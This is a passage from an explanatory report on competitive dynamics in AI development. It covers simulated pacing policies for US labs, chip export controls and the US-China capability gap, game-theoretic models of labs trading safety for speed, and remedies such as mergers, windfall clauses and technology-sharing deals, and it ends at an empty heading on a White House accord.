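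The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to pace American labs. The simplest is a temporary pause. Compute floors would reserve, for example, 70% of a lab's compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results it must publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. A research lag would let labs do AI research only with models above a certain age, perhaps nine months. Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors would estimate the danger each lab poses, and the government would cap it. Gan simulates a version of each.

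| Leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe | From leader's AI | From follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Compute floors (5% for capability research) | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |

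*The last two columns show which country's AI causes the catastrophe first. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Taken alone, the danger from the leader's own AI falls from 75% to 65% with the ceiling and to 68% with the lag. But both slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up. With the ceiling, the leader's total hazard falls from 1.39 to about 1.05, while the follower's rises from about 0.2 to about 2.5.

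This contradicts the AI Futures Project's own ranking. The project considers a well-run risk ceiling the ideal policy, partly because it puts the delay late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and AI is most useful for safety research. It criticises fixed compute shares because they add most of the extra time at low capability. Gan, however, finds that early delay is better when the follower keeps racing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that time at lower capability may be preferable if rivals can easily steal or imitate a lab's models. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether China would keep racing, and the simulations assume that it would.

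More delay isn't always safer either. If the compute floors left only 0.85% for capability research, the leader's AI would cause a catastrophe in 4% of cases, but the follower's would do so in 64%. A government that ignored the rival when choosing the safest constant share would pick 0.06%, and the follower would overtake after about 14 months.

The most fragile assumption is that the danger ends when one country finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to contain the other's. If both countries' AI instead remains dangerous until each has finished, the global risk is 99% at full speed, 94% with the 12-month pause and 86% with the compute floors. Improving the follower's safety then matters far more. With slightly looser floors, the risk falls from 90% to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. A leader that cannot stop its rival may therefore gain a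 lot by sharing safety research with it.

All these percentages are based on an assumed 75% risk for a single country at full speed, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for judging how dangerous AI is. Even the comparisons depend on timing. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best pause would leave a risk of 49%, not 29%.

### Chip controls and the gap in 2026

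In Gan's equation, American export controls on chips lower the follower's own research speed, $a$, or its growth, while better security at American labs lowers diffusion, $\delta$. In the full model, cutting the follower's research speed by 25% extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion extends it to 14.9. If the leader used the extra time to pause for longer, the global risk would fall from 29% to 24% in the first case and to 18% in the second.

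Chip controls have to be severe to achieve this, because under the same square-root rule the follower must lose about 44% of its research compute to slow down by 25%. Controls could also provoke a response that cancels their effect. In the six-month example, if controls cut the follower's own research speed by 25% but the response made diffusion just over a quarter faster, the catch-up time would still be 12 months.

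Estimates of the actual gap differ widely, partly because some measure it in months and others in test scores. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier.

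Gaps measured in scores sound much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. State-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

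The estimates in percent and in months can both be right. If the best score on a test rises by a third of a percent a month, a gap of 2.7% equals about eight months of progress. Months are the more useful unit here because the catch-up formula uses them.

By late November the gap seemed to be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Because the gap can narrow and widen within a few months, it is a poor basis for a year-long pause.

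CAISI compares publicly released models, so the American lead may be larger if US labs hold back stronger ones. A single figure for the gap also hides differences between fields. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June, although CAISI found it behind the American frontier overall. Brookings also reports that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services rather than reach AGI, so the distance to the frontier may not measure progress towards their goal.

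Diffusion is harder to measure than the gap, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of its speed. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A follower with enough chips to run the open models can therefore stay roughly that close without doing any frontier research. Chinese labs build many of the leading open-weight models and quickly overtake one another. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at cyberattack tasks as of June, and CAISI then found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, outperformed it.

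Distillation and copied ideas, which the AI Futures Project thinks account for much of China's progress, are harder to separate from a follower's own work. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that after OpenAI showed that its o1 model improved with more time to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the first to produce a comparable model, using a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that the approach worked, which is diffusion, but its efficiency was at least partly its own achievement. In Gan's equation, diffusion belongs to $\delta$ and DeepSeek's own contribution to $a$, but a benchmark score combines the two.

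Chip controls can make a lab more efficient and still leave it slower than it would have been with more chips. DeepSeek's success persuaded some people that the controls are futile because scarcity pushed Chinese labs to do more with less. The German broadcaster DW similarly reports that the controls led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built on "good enough" technology. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, credits the controls, along with American and allied innovation, with preserving the lead in compute. This could be true even if the controls also made Chinese labs more efficient.

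No evidence here shows how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls. Even a before-and-after comparison is difficult, because the US government has kept changing the rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists several rounds of changes that added technologies and altered the performance thresholds for chips. The wider gap in November doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls either, because the crackdown on distillation had been added to them. American labs were also delegating more of their own research to AI, which could have widened the gap even if China had not slowed.

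## Trading safety for speed in a race to be first

A lab that is comfortably ahead can take precautions that could lose it the race if its rivals were close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to finish sooner by skimping on safety. Several later models extend this one.

Each team has a capability $c$, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's level of safety.

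A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ the enmity between the teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to $\mu$, so $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If $\mu$ is 1, the strongest possible team taking every precaution only ties with the weakest possible team taking none. If $\mu$ is 4, a weak team can rarely make up the difference by skipping precautions.

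### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s_L$, the follower can win only by choosing a safety below $s_L - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most about $s_L - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s_L$. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

$$s_L - \Delta > (1-e)\,s_L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s_L > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

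The leader chooses the highest safety that gives the follower no reason to do this:

$$s_L = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety of $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. The follower chooses 0.2, so both teams score about 0.3 and the leader narrowly wins. If the leader chose a safety of 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.4. The follower would prefer this because its expected payoff would also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.28 if it let the leader win.

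In this equilibrium the leader gets 0.5 and the follower 0.2. Both would do better, getting 1 and 0.4, if the leader took every precaution and the follower let it win. But the follower could then win with a safety level of almost 0.7, so the leader can't risk taking every precaution.

The risk depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing to each other. With the same capabilities, the leader could take every precaution if enmity were 0.3, but the chance of disaster would rise to 70% if enmity were 1.

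### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity ($e$) | Weight of capability ($\mu$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
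| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when capability counts for more or enmity is lower, and it usually rises with the number of teams. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu$ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

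The race is safer when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two such teams, each sees an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race, but the team that makes it has a 50% chance of winning and facing the extra danger. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When all capabilities are public, two teams that are almost level cut safety drastically.

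The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* makes the stronger claim that danger increases the more teams know about one another. The paper's formulas don't always support this. In the third row, for example, revealing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

Complete ignorance is also hard to imagine now. Armstrong and colleagues defended that assumption by pointing out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs test their models constantly and publish many of the results, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

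### When disclosure helps

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by $d$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m\,d)}.$$

The parameter $m$ is called the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if $m$ is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

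For two states that know they are exactly level, the equilibrium is easy to derive. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $m\varepsilon/4$, and winning instead of losing is worth $e \times s$. The cost is $\varepsilon/2$, because half the time it will win anyway and face the extra danger. Setting the two equal gives

$$s = \frac{2}{e\,m},$$

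up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both states take every precaution if $m$ is 2. The chance of disaster is 44% if $m$ is 4, 63% if it is 6 and 78% if it is 10.

So luck makes close races much safer, and close races are the ones that disclosure makes dangerous. Luck reduces the danger less when states know only their own capability. Much of the danger then comes from weak states that expect to be behind, and disclosure would show some of them that they are too far behind to compete. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure therefore reduces the risk when $m$ is below 6 and increases it when $m$ is above 6. They conclude that states should be open early on, when nobody is sure what will work, but that openness becomes dangerous near the end of the race.

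Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain the participants sound about the pace of progress, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States went on to spend heavily on speed. It carried out the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

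They also give four cases to illustrate the effect of information.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Capabilities public** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race shows how secrecy can frighten a country into racing. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own missile force in response. In 1961, when the United States had 40 long-range missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

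The table has one case per cell, so it can only illustrate the theory. South Africa and the Soviet Union differed in far more than secrecy, and the large gap in the missile race existed mainly in American estimates.

Disclosure can also help labs keep an agreement to slow down, because they need to know that nobody is secretly building a stronger AI system. These one-shot models leave out that benefit.

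The assumption about whose precautions count also matters, particularly for AI. If the losing side also tests or deploys a dangerous system, its precautions count too, and each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. With enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 55% as much safety when both states' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count.

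### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Rivals in these models choose their level of safety once and have no option to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or learn more about it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Either state's deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both.

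A safety improvement then has two effects. It makes each deployment less dangerous, but it also encourages states to deploy versions they had been avoiding, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose a government uses a weak version with a 5% risk of disaster because the powerful one has a 20% risk. If research cuts the 20% to 16% and the government switches, the risk it creates more than triples. Research would have to bring the powerful version's risk below 5% for the switch to make the world safer.

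In one simulation by Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back unless it catches up. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if they draw level, both use a weaker version with a 5% risk. Lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous overall, although further improvements reduce the danger again. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which governments might field after some safety improvements but before the weapons are safe.

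Safety research can still be worthwhile. If enmity is high enough that both states would deploy their most powerful version anyway, making that version safer can only help. A partial improvement is most likely to backfire when the rivals are holding back out of fear. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might then wait to share their results until the improvement is large, or work on making the weaker version safer.

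Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about how the gap between competitors affects safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider gap always makes the leader safer, but in the model of Stafford and colleagues it can make the follower reckless. In one example, a follower that deploys its best version has an 11% risk of causing a disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally capable with a risk of only 1%. But if it badly wants to avoid losing and its existing technology has a decent chance of winning, it accepts the higher risk instead of waiting. Closing the gap would then make the race safer.

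If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is too weak, the follower stays out of the race and the gap is safer than a tie. As a follower catches up, the danger may therefore rise before it falls. Stafford and colleagues warn other countries not to conclude that they should help one side catch up or pull ahead. In their model, lowering enmity is a more reliable remedy because higher enmity never reduces the risk.

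### Racing for something not worth having

Economists have since turned from rival states to the structure of the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first. Putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of doom, a catastrophe that harms every firm.

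They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put a larger share of it into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

A simplified version with invented numbers behaves the same way. Each firm puts a share $a$ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI in any year is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and if it gets there first, the chance of doom is $a$. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while doom gives every firm −1. Firms discount the future by 10% a year.

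Suppose the industry could reach AGI in a year, on average, by spending all its resources on speed. If one firm controls all the resources, it spends 14% of them on speed and takes about seven years, with a 14% risk of doom. Two equal firms spend 22%, five spend 27% and ten spend 29%. With ten firms, AGI takes about three and a half years and the risk of doom is twice as high as with a single firm.

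In the next table, each firm has its own resources, so adding firms also makes the industry larger. A firm working alone and spending all its resources on speed would need ten years to reach AGI if it is small and one year if it is large.

| Firms | Risk of doom with small firms | Risk of doom with large firms | Average value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | Positive |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | Zero |
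| 5 | 27% | 28% | Negative |

The critical number here is three. With five small firms, each has about a 15% chance of a safe win and a 27% chance of suffering doom, so AGI is worth −0.12 to it on average. A firm that quits gives up its chance of winning but still suffers doom if a rival causes it, so AGI is worth −0.27 to that firm if the other four carry on as before. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms facing this choice "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

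*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls conditions like these a "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest despite an expected loss. Gan's calibrated model divides the labs' speed into the part due to this contest and the part due to the hazard externality, the danger to others that each lab ignores.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of those resources on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number. The simplified model suggests why. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to be first and also brings AGI forward for everyone. If AGI is worth having on average, both effects give the firm a reason to hurry. But firms with more resources will reach AGI soon anyway, so hurrying saves little time, and each firm can shift some of its spending to safety.

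If AGI has a negative average value, a firm has a reason to delay it by spending less on speed. But when every firm has more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does, so holding back delays it less. Each firm therefore spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

Limiting the labs' compute could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous when it arrives, depending on how many labs compete, how likely doom is and how much the labs value the prize. Even with two firms, the benefit of extra resources might be smaller than the table suggests. In the example, AGI arrives in about two years with large firms and 21 with small ones. If safety knowledge accumulates over time, as Gan assumes, the large firms would build AGI before much of that knowledge was available.

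The model may also explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Amodei's proposals fit that explanation, but they also fit an attempt by a leading firm to protect its position.

### Changing the incentives

Mergers are the most direct way to reduce the number of competitors, and Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both find that they can reduce risk. In the stripped-down example, combining five firms into two lowers the risk of doom from 27% to 22%. But a merger of American labs would not reduce the number of countries in the race, and it would concentrate control of a powerful technology, a drawback that is not included in the example.

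A firm can also commit to being careful. Suppose one of the two large firms in the example binds itself to spend only 15% on speed instead of 21%. Its rival then does best by cutting its own share to about 20%, because losing to a careful firm is less dangerous. The risk of doom falls from 21% to 18%, and both firms are better off.

But the committed firm's expected payoff rises by only 3%, while its rival's rises by 49%, so each firm would rather the other made the commitment. The commitment also works only if it is hard to break, because once the rival has slowed down, the committed firm would do best to go back to 21%.

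A government could enter the race with a project designed to put safety first. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that this could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The effect on private firms depends on whether the project replaces a competitor or adds one. If a public project that spends 10% on speed replaces one of three large firms, the other two cut the share they spend on speed from 25% to 23%, and the risk of doom falls to 20%. If it joins two existing firms, they raise their share from 21% to 23%. The overall risk still falls slightly, from 21% to 20%, because the public project sometimes wins.

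Governments can also change what firms pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors that buy compute for both performance and safety. If the competitors are alike, a higher price improves safety only when performance scales faster with compute than safety does. This is probably because more expensive compute reduces both, so it helps only if performance falls more. If safety research needs more compute than capability research does, a tax on chips would do harm.

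A large enough subsidy to a single firm can make the probability of disaster as low as a government likes. Subsidising a firm that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases the risk. One plausible explanation is that the subsidy makes the slightly safer firm a stronger rival, and the others cut corners to keep up. A government would therefore need to know how much two labs differ in their concern for safety, not just which has the better reputation.

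*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that legal liability can help prevent extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue, because the same alignment failure could cause either a smaller accident or an existential one. A firm that fears paying for the smaller accident therefore has a reason to prevent both.

Another approach is to make losing less painful. Under a windfall clause, AI firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this to *Racing to the Precipice*. Let $\tau$ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let $e_d$ measure how little the firms value the donations, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The firms then behave as if their enmity were

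$$e \times \frac{1 - \tau}{1 - \tau e_d}.$$

In the earlier example, capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.6 led to a 50% chance of disaster. If $e_d$ is 0.2 and both firms pledge 56% of the prize, their effective enmity halves to 0.3, so the leader can take every precaution. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89, even though it gives away more than half of its winnings, and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.62. Bova and colleagues find more generally that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

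If firms consider the donations worthless, $e_d$ is 1 and the clause changes nothing. The clause also depends on the winner keeping its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay. They propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, which removes the fear of being the only one to pledge. They also show that firms rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. However, a clause about profits would have little effect on governments that want AI for military advantage.

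Rival states might share technology instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader gives the follower some of its discoveries and the follower agrees to stay out of the race for the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons.

Paying the follower to stay out would not work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology instead keeps the follower strong enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap between them is moderate, because a follower that is too close prefers to compete and one that is too far behind has no threat to bargain with.

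## How much of the labs' speed comes from competition

A lab would have some reason to hurry even without competitors, because profit is worth more the sooner it comes. Gan asks how much of the labs' speed this explains and how much competition adds. In the model, three identical labs each develop their own AI during the takeoff period. They discount the future, they all suffer if any of them causes a catastrophe, and they compete for a commercial prize that is easier to win by finishing early.

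Gan compares the race with a common rule that binds all three labs to the single research share that maximises their combined payoff. The labs finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under the common rule.

### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Each lab's payoff is

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(B + \Pi p).$$

Here $H$ is the industry's total hazard over the takeoff period, so $e^{-H}$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each lab contributes a third of $H$ when all the labs go at the same speed. A lab finishes after $T$ months and discounts the future at a rate $r$ of 0.25% a month. It is worth $B$ without the prize and wins the prize, $\Pi$, with probability $p$. Gan sets $\Pi$ at three times $B$.

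The contest sensitivity, $\kappa$, determines how much a head start helps. If a lab finishes $m$ months before a rival, its odds of beating that rival to the prize rise by a factor of $e^{\kappa m}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, which is far from winner-take-all. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

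Suppose all three labs are going at full speed and one considers finishing a month later. If all three did so, safety research would have more time and $H$ would fall by 0.0825, from 1.39 to about 1.31. A delay by one lab lowers $H$ by a third as much, which raises that lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. But discounting lowers the payoff by 0.25%, and the lab's chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces $B + \Pi p$ by 2.5%. These losses equal the gain, so the lab has no reason to change its speed.

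Let $V$ be the reduction in $H$ when all the labs take one more month. With $N$ labs, and with $\pi$ as the prize's share of the industry's total value (half, in this case), a lab accepts the month if

$$\frac{V}{N} \geq r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

A common rule delays all the labs together. It counts the whole reduction in hazard, and it leaves every lab's odds of winning unchanged, so discounting is the only cost. The labs should therefore accept the month if

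$$V \geq r.$$

The racing lab's threshold of 8.25% is 33 times the common rule's 0.25%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing lab's threshold, the hazard externality (the danger to the other labs that each lab ignores) for 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5.

### Splitting up the gap

As the labs slow down, $V$ falls, because by then safety research has removed much of the danger. They stop slowing down when $V$ falls to their threshold. Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two competitive forces were present.

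| | Threshold for $V$ | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

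The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Finishing a month sooner is worth 2.75% to a racing lab, and the lab counts only a third of the danger, so its threshold is 3 × 2.75%. Without the contest, the threshold would be 3 × 0.25%. If the lab counted all of the danger, it would be 1 × 2.75%. Asking how much of the labs' speed comes from the contest is a little like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The average is a reasonable convention for dividing the speed between the two forces, but no experiment could confirm it.

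The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%.

| Contest's share of the gap | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. But both forces exist only because there is more than one lab. A single lab would bear all the danger to the industry and have no rivals to beat, so it would behave exactly as the common rule requires. In this broader sense, competition explains the whole gap in the model.

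Having fewer competitors therefore lowers the risk even without a rule. In Gan's model, with two labs, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research and the risk is 53%. With four or five, each uses 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the number of competitors has a similar effect when firms divide a fixed pool of resources. In calculating these percentages, Gan assumes that an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If it does, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

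The 69 months measure the pressure to race and are not a practical target. The common rule serves only the labs' own payoffs, so it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone outside the industry loses in a catastrophe. It also leaves out foreign rivals, which could overtake labs that slowed this much. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, they would use 7.7% of their compute for capability research, finish in 30 months and face a 47% risk.

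### How far to trust the split

The model assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research. Gan chose the strength of the contest, $\kappa$, to match that assumption rather than a measurement. At the resulting speed, the threshold has to be 8.25%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, and the contest accounts for the other 7.5 by construction. The contest's share therefore includes any reason to hurry that the model leaves out.

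Impatience may be one such reason. Gan's discount rate amounts to 3% a year, which is low for companies that depend on new investment. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a leaked filing that Connor Martin cites in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. If the labs discounted the future at 10% a year, discounting and the externality would account for 2.5 of the 8.25 points. At 33%, they would account for all 8.25, even with no contest in the model.

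The labs may also think the danger is smaller than Gan assumes. If they put the full-speed risk at 10%, in line with the higher medians in surveys of AI researchers, $V$ at full speed would be 0.63%, below the 0.75% threshold that applies without a contest. They would then spend more than half of their compute on capability research even with no prize to win. But in the model, labs that believed in a 75% risk, discounted at 3% a year and still raced this hard would need a further motive.

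The results are also sensitive to the motive's strength. If $\kappa$ were half as large, the labs would spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would go as fast as they could. An estimate of $\kappa$ from real markets would have to be fairly precise to be useful.

Gan varied the other assumptions one at a time, adjusting $\kappa$ each time so that the labs still used half of their compute for capability research.

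| Assumption changed | Share of the gap that removing the contest first closes |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 92% |
| Full-speed risk of 50% | 86% |
| Five labs | 83% |
| Full-speed risk of 20% | 58% |
| Full-speed risk of 15% | 35% |
| Full-speed risk below about 11.8% | No value of $\kappa$ fits |
| Takeoff period shorter than about 13 months | No value of $\kappa$ fits |

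At low risks the fit fails because discounting and the externality already push the labs past the assumed speed. It also fails for short takeoff periods, because delay adds safety knowledge but prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous. At full speed with an 18-month takeoff period, the extra safety knowledge removes 10.8% and the exposure adds back 2.6%. With a 9-month takeoff period, the same 75% risk occurs in half the time, so the exposure adds back 6.4%, while the benefit is almost unchanged at 11.0%. A lab whose rivals spend 50% on capability research then does better by going at full speed or by almost stopping, and no value of $\kappa$ makes 50% its best choice. The fit also fails if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having AI in use rather than from training stronger AI.

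Takeoff periods this short are plausible, since some of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts are below 13 months. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.075, labs facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff period race at the maximum speed, so the failure doesn't mean that they would slow down. In both cases, removing the contest still closes over 90% of the gap.

### One lab slowing alone

A lab that wanted to set an example would achieve much less than a common rule.

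| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, restricting one of the three labs achieves 27 to 30% of the reduction that the same restriction on all three would. The rivals slow down a little because, with one lab almost out of the contest, each of them expects to win about half of the time instead of a third. They would therefore lose more in a catastrophe, and better odds would add proportionally less to their expected payoff. This response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were somewhat smaller, a modest cut by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

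Under Gan's payoff formula, the choice between racing and keeping to the common rule's pace is a prisoner's dilemma. If each lab gets 100 when all three race, each gets about 330 when all three follow the rule. But a lab that returned to full speed while the other two kept to the rule would get about 470, even though this would raise the risk of catastrophe from 6% to about 40%. If only one lab slowed to the rule's pace, it would get about 80, and each of its rivals would get more than 200.

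A voluntary pledge would therefore collapse in this model, although all three labs would gain if everyone kept it. But each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so none can offer to stay slow only as long as the others do.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds that an idealised form of open source slows a race, even though every lab can build on the others' work. In this form, all the labs publish their capability findings immediately and work from one shared frontier.

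In that case, a lab's research brings every lab's finishing date forward by the same amount, so it cannot improve that lab's chance of winning. It also adds to the danger of their shared frontier. If a lab contributes a third of the research, a slight cut by that lab changes both the danger and the finishing date by a third as much as a joint cut would. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, the lab faces the same condition as under the common rule, $V \geq r$. The labs would voluntarily slow to an average research share of 0.06%.

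Real publication would fall short of this. Part of the contest would return if a lab kept some research private or published its findings after six months, which would give it a six-month head start. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this calculation, could also read the findings, so in the two-country model they would no longer have a gap to close.

Gan also assumes that the labs keep their value after giving away what they know. In practice, newcomers could use the same findings to compete for the labs' customers, so a lab would have a strong reason not to publish. The result is most useful for showing that the openness that affects speed is the sharing of findings. If labs disclosed only how much compute they use for safety, the contest would continue.

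### The White House accord

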